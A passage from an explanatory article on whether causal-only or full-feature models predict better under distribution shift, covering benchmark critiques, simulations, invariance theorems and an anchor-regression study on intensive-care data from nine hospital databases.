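| Missing causes | Nobody measured X1, and it shifts by 3 | 11 | 0.76 |

The explanations imply different effects for stronger shifts. In the first row, the causal model would outperform the full model once the shift exceeded 2.45. In the other two, the full model's advantage would grow with the shift. Labeling X1 correctly would make the causal model stable in the second row, but the third row has no measured cause to label.

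Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the shifts in their data may be weak, and in their own simulations causal variables gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health coverage and voting. They found that the relation between the outcome and many non-causal variables hardly changed between environments, so leaving those variables out could only lose information.

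Another simulation uses Y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, where x is the causal variable and r contains the non-causal ones. The sign s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test data. If r is independent of x and bᵀr has mean 0 and variance v, the full model has a risk of 1 when the sign stays the same and 1 + 4v when it flips, while the model with only x has a risk of 1 + v in both cases. The example clearly shows that the causal model predicts better when the sign flips, but r also affects Y in the equation as written and is therefore also a cause. The difference between x and r here is that the coefficient of x is stable.

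Real shifts may also affect all the variables slightly. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, compared daily sales of 50 items between one store and nine others. The differences looked like sampling noise with an inflated variance, as if the possible combinations of predictors and outcome had been randomly reweighted for each store. Under such a model, the distribution of Y given any set of predictors can change a little, so no set is exactly invariant. It is then reasonable to use all the variables and allow for the extra uncertainty.

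**Possibly mislabelled causes.** In the income and health coverage tasks, Machlanski and colleagues found that several variables labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, including place of birth and race for income, and age for health coverage. They conclude that the labels are wrong or that there are unmeasured common causes. But if the plots consider one variable at a time, a shift in another cause could also explain the changes. In the earlier model where P and Q are both parents of Y, a shift in Q changes the relation between Y and P when Q is not accounted for, even if both labels are correct and all variables are measured.

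Nastl and Hardt tested their labels by removing each causal variable in turn and by adding single variables to the arguably causal group. Apart from the task about pupils' answers, no reduced causal set did better than the full set. These tests protect against one wrong label but not several. They also don't address the strictness of the causal label, which excludes many likely causes, such as obesity for diabetes. Widening the group to the arguably causal variables removed most of the disadvantage, and in 15 tasks the drop in accuracy was then indistinguishable from that of the full model. The added likely causes plausibly explain this improvement, but the wider group also contains variables that the outcome affects, which may account for some of it.

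Machlanski and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely claim to have measured every cause of a real outcome. Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of full models to shifts in hidden common causes. The five tasks with effects of the outcome are consistent with this explanation, since such effects carry information about unmeasured causes. They are equally consistent with weak shifts, because an effect that hardly shifts is also useful for prediction.

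ICP's mostly empty answers are also inconclusive, because they could come from missing causes or from environments that are too similar. Reporting how many sets the test accepted would distinguish these cases. Separating the effect of weak shifts from other explanations would require running the same task at several strengths of shift.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why a full model could be right in principle. They argue that if environments are reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one has the fewest errors in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the predictors (covariate shift), but it can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, suppose 60% of people with certain characteristics have the outcome. Doubling the weight of those without it reduces the share to 43%, which changes the best guess for people with those characteristics.

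### When ordinary training is enough

Ordinary training can also do well because the training environments already differ a lot. In version A, least squares on the pooled data is anchor regression with γ = 1, so it is the best linear rule for squared shifts up to the variance seen in training. If future shifts are no larger than past ones, other methods can improve on it only slightly.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, make a similar argument. In their linear example, z1 causes y and y causes z2. The regression gives z2 the weight b/(b + c), where b is the noise variance of y and c is that of z2. If c is much larger than b, the regression nearly ignores z2 and is close to the causal regression. They interpret this as a benefit of shifts between environments, although a z2 that was equally noisy everywhere would have the same effect without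 any shift. In their experiments, including some on images of digits with misleading colours, models did better when the training environments differed more.

The theorems are weaker support than the experiments. According to one proposition, pooled least squares gives an invariant prediction if the causal relation is linear and the same in every environment. If this condition concerns only the equation for Y, Version A meets it, but the pooled regression still gives X2 a weight of 0.13 at shifts of 0 and 3. The proposition also requires that no predictor that is an effect of Y shifts.

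Another theorem is meant to give an upper bound on the share of environments in which a prediction function is wrong. It assumes that the environments differ by at most α, and the bound falls as α rises. The theorem can't be correct, because environments that meet the assumption for a small α also meet it for any larger one. One could therefore choose a large α and conclude that any prediction function, even one that ignores the data, is right in nearly every environment. The formula matches Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives a lower bound on the error rather than an upper one.

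### Anchor regression in intensive care

Anchor regression is a natural fit for hospital data. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on which patients a hospital gives them to. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used data on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict blood creatinine, blood lactate, kidney failure and circulatory failure some hours ahead. They took the database as the anchor. Besides the linear method, they developed anchor boosting, which uses the same penalty with decision trees but has no comparable guarantee.

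They set aside the three databases that differed most from the others, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, and used them only for testing. They trained on five of the other six and tested on the sixth.

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear method reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases. Because these reductions look small, Londschien and colleagues also calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model of its own. For several databases, the penalty roughly doubled that number. By this measure, the gains were largest for the databases least like the training data, where a local model needed few patients to reach the same accuracy.

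These gains depend on a good value of γ, which was difficult to find. Londschien and colleagues tried choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. Such values were reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. For the linear method, increasing the overall shrinkage of the coefficients tenfold also reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten, so γ can't be chosen from the expected size of the shifts alone.

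The data also violated the theory's assumptions. Some databases were harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to shifts, and these differences in error were much larger than the gains from the penalty. But the penalty still helped predict lactate when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which the patient's condition affects because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay.

Londschien and colleagues compared anchor methods with ordinary training on the same variables. They did not test a model that used only causes or only a stable set, so the results support reducing the weight of unstable relations but don't show whether removing some variables would have worked better.

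For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients matched the anchor models trained on the six large databases. Londschien and colleagues recommend refitting the external model on local data when there are some, but not enough to train a good model from scratch.
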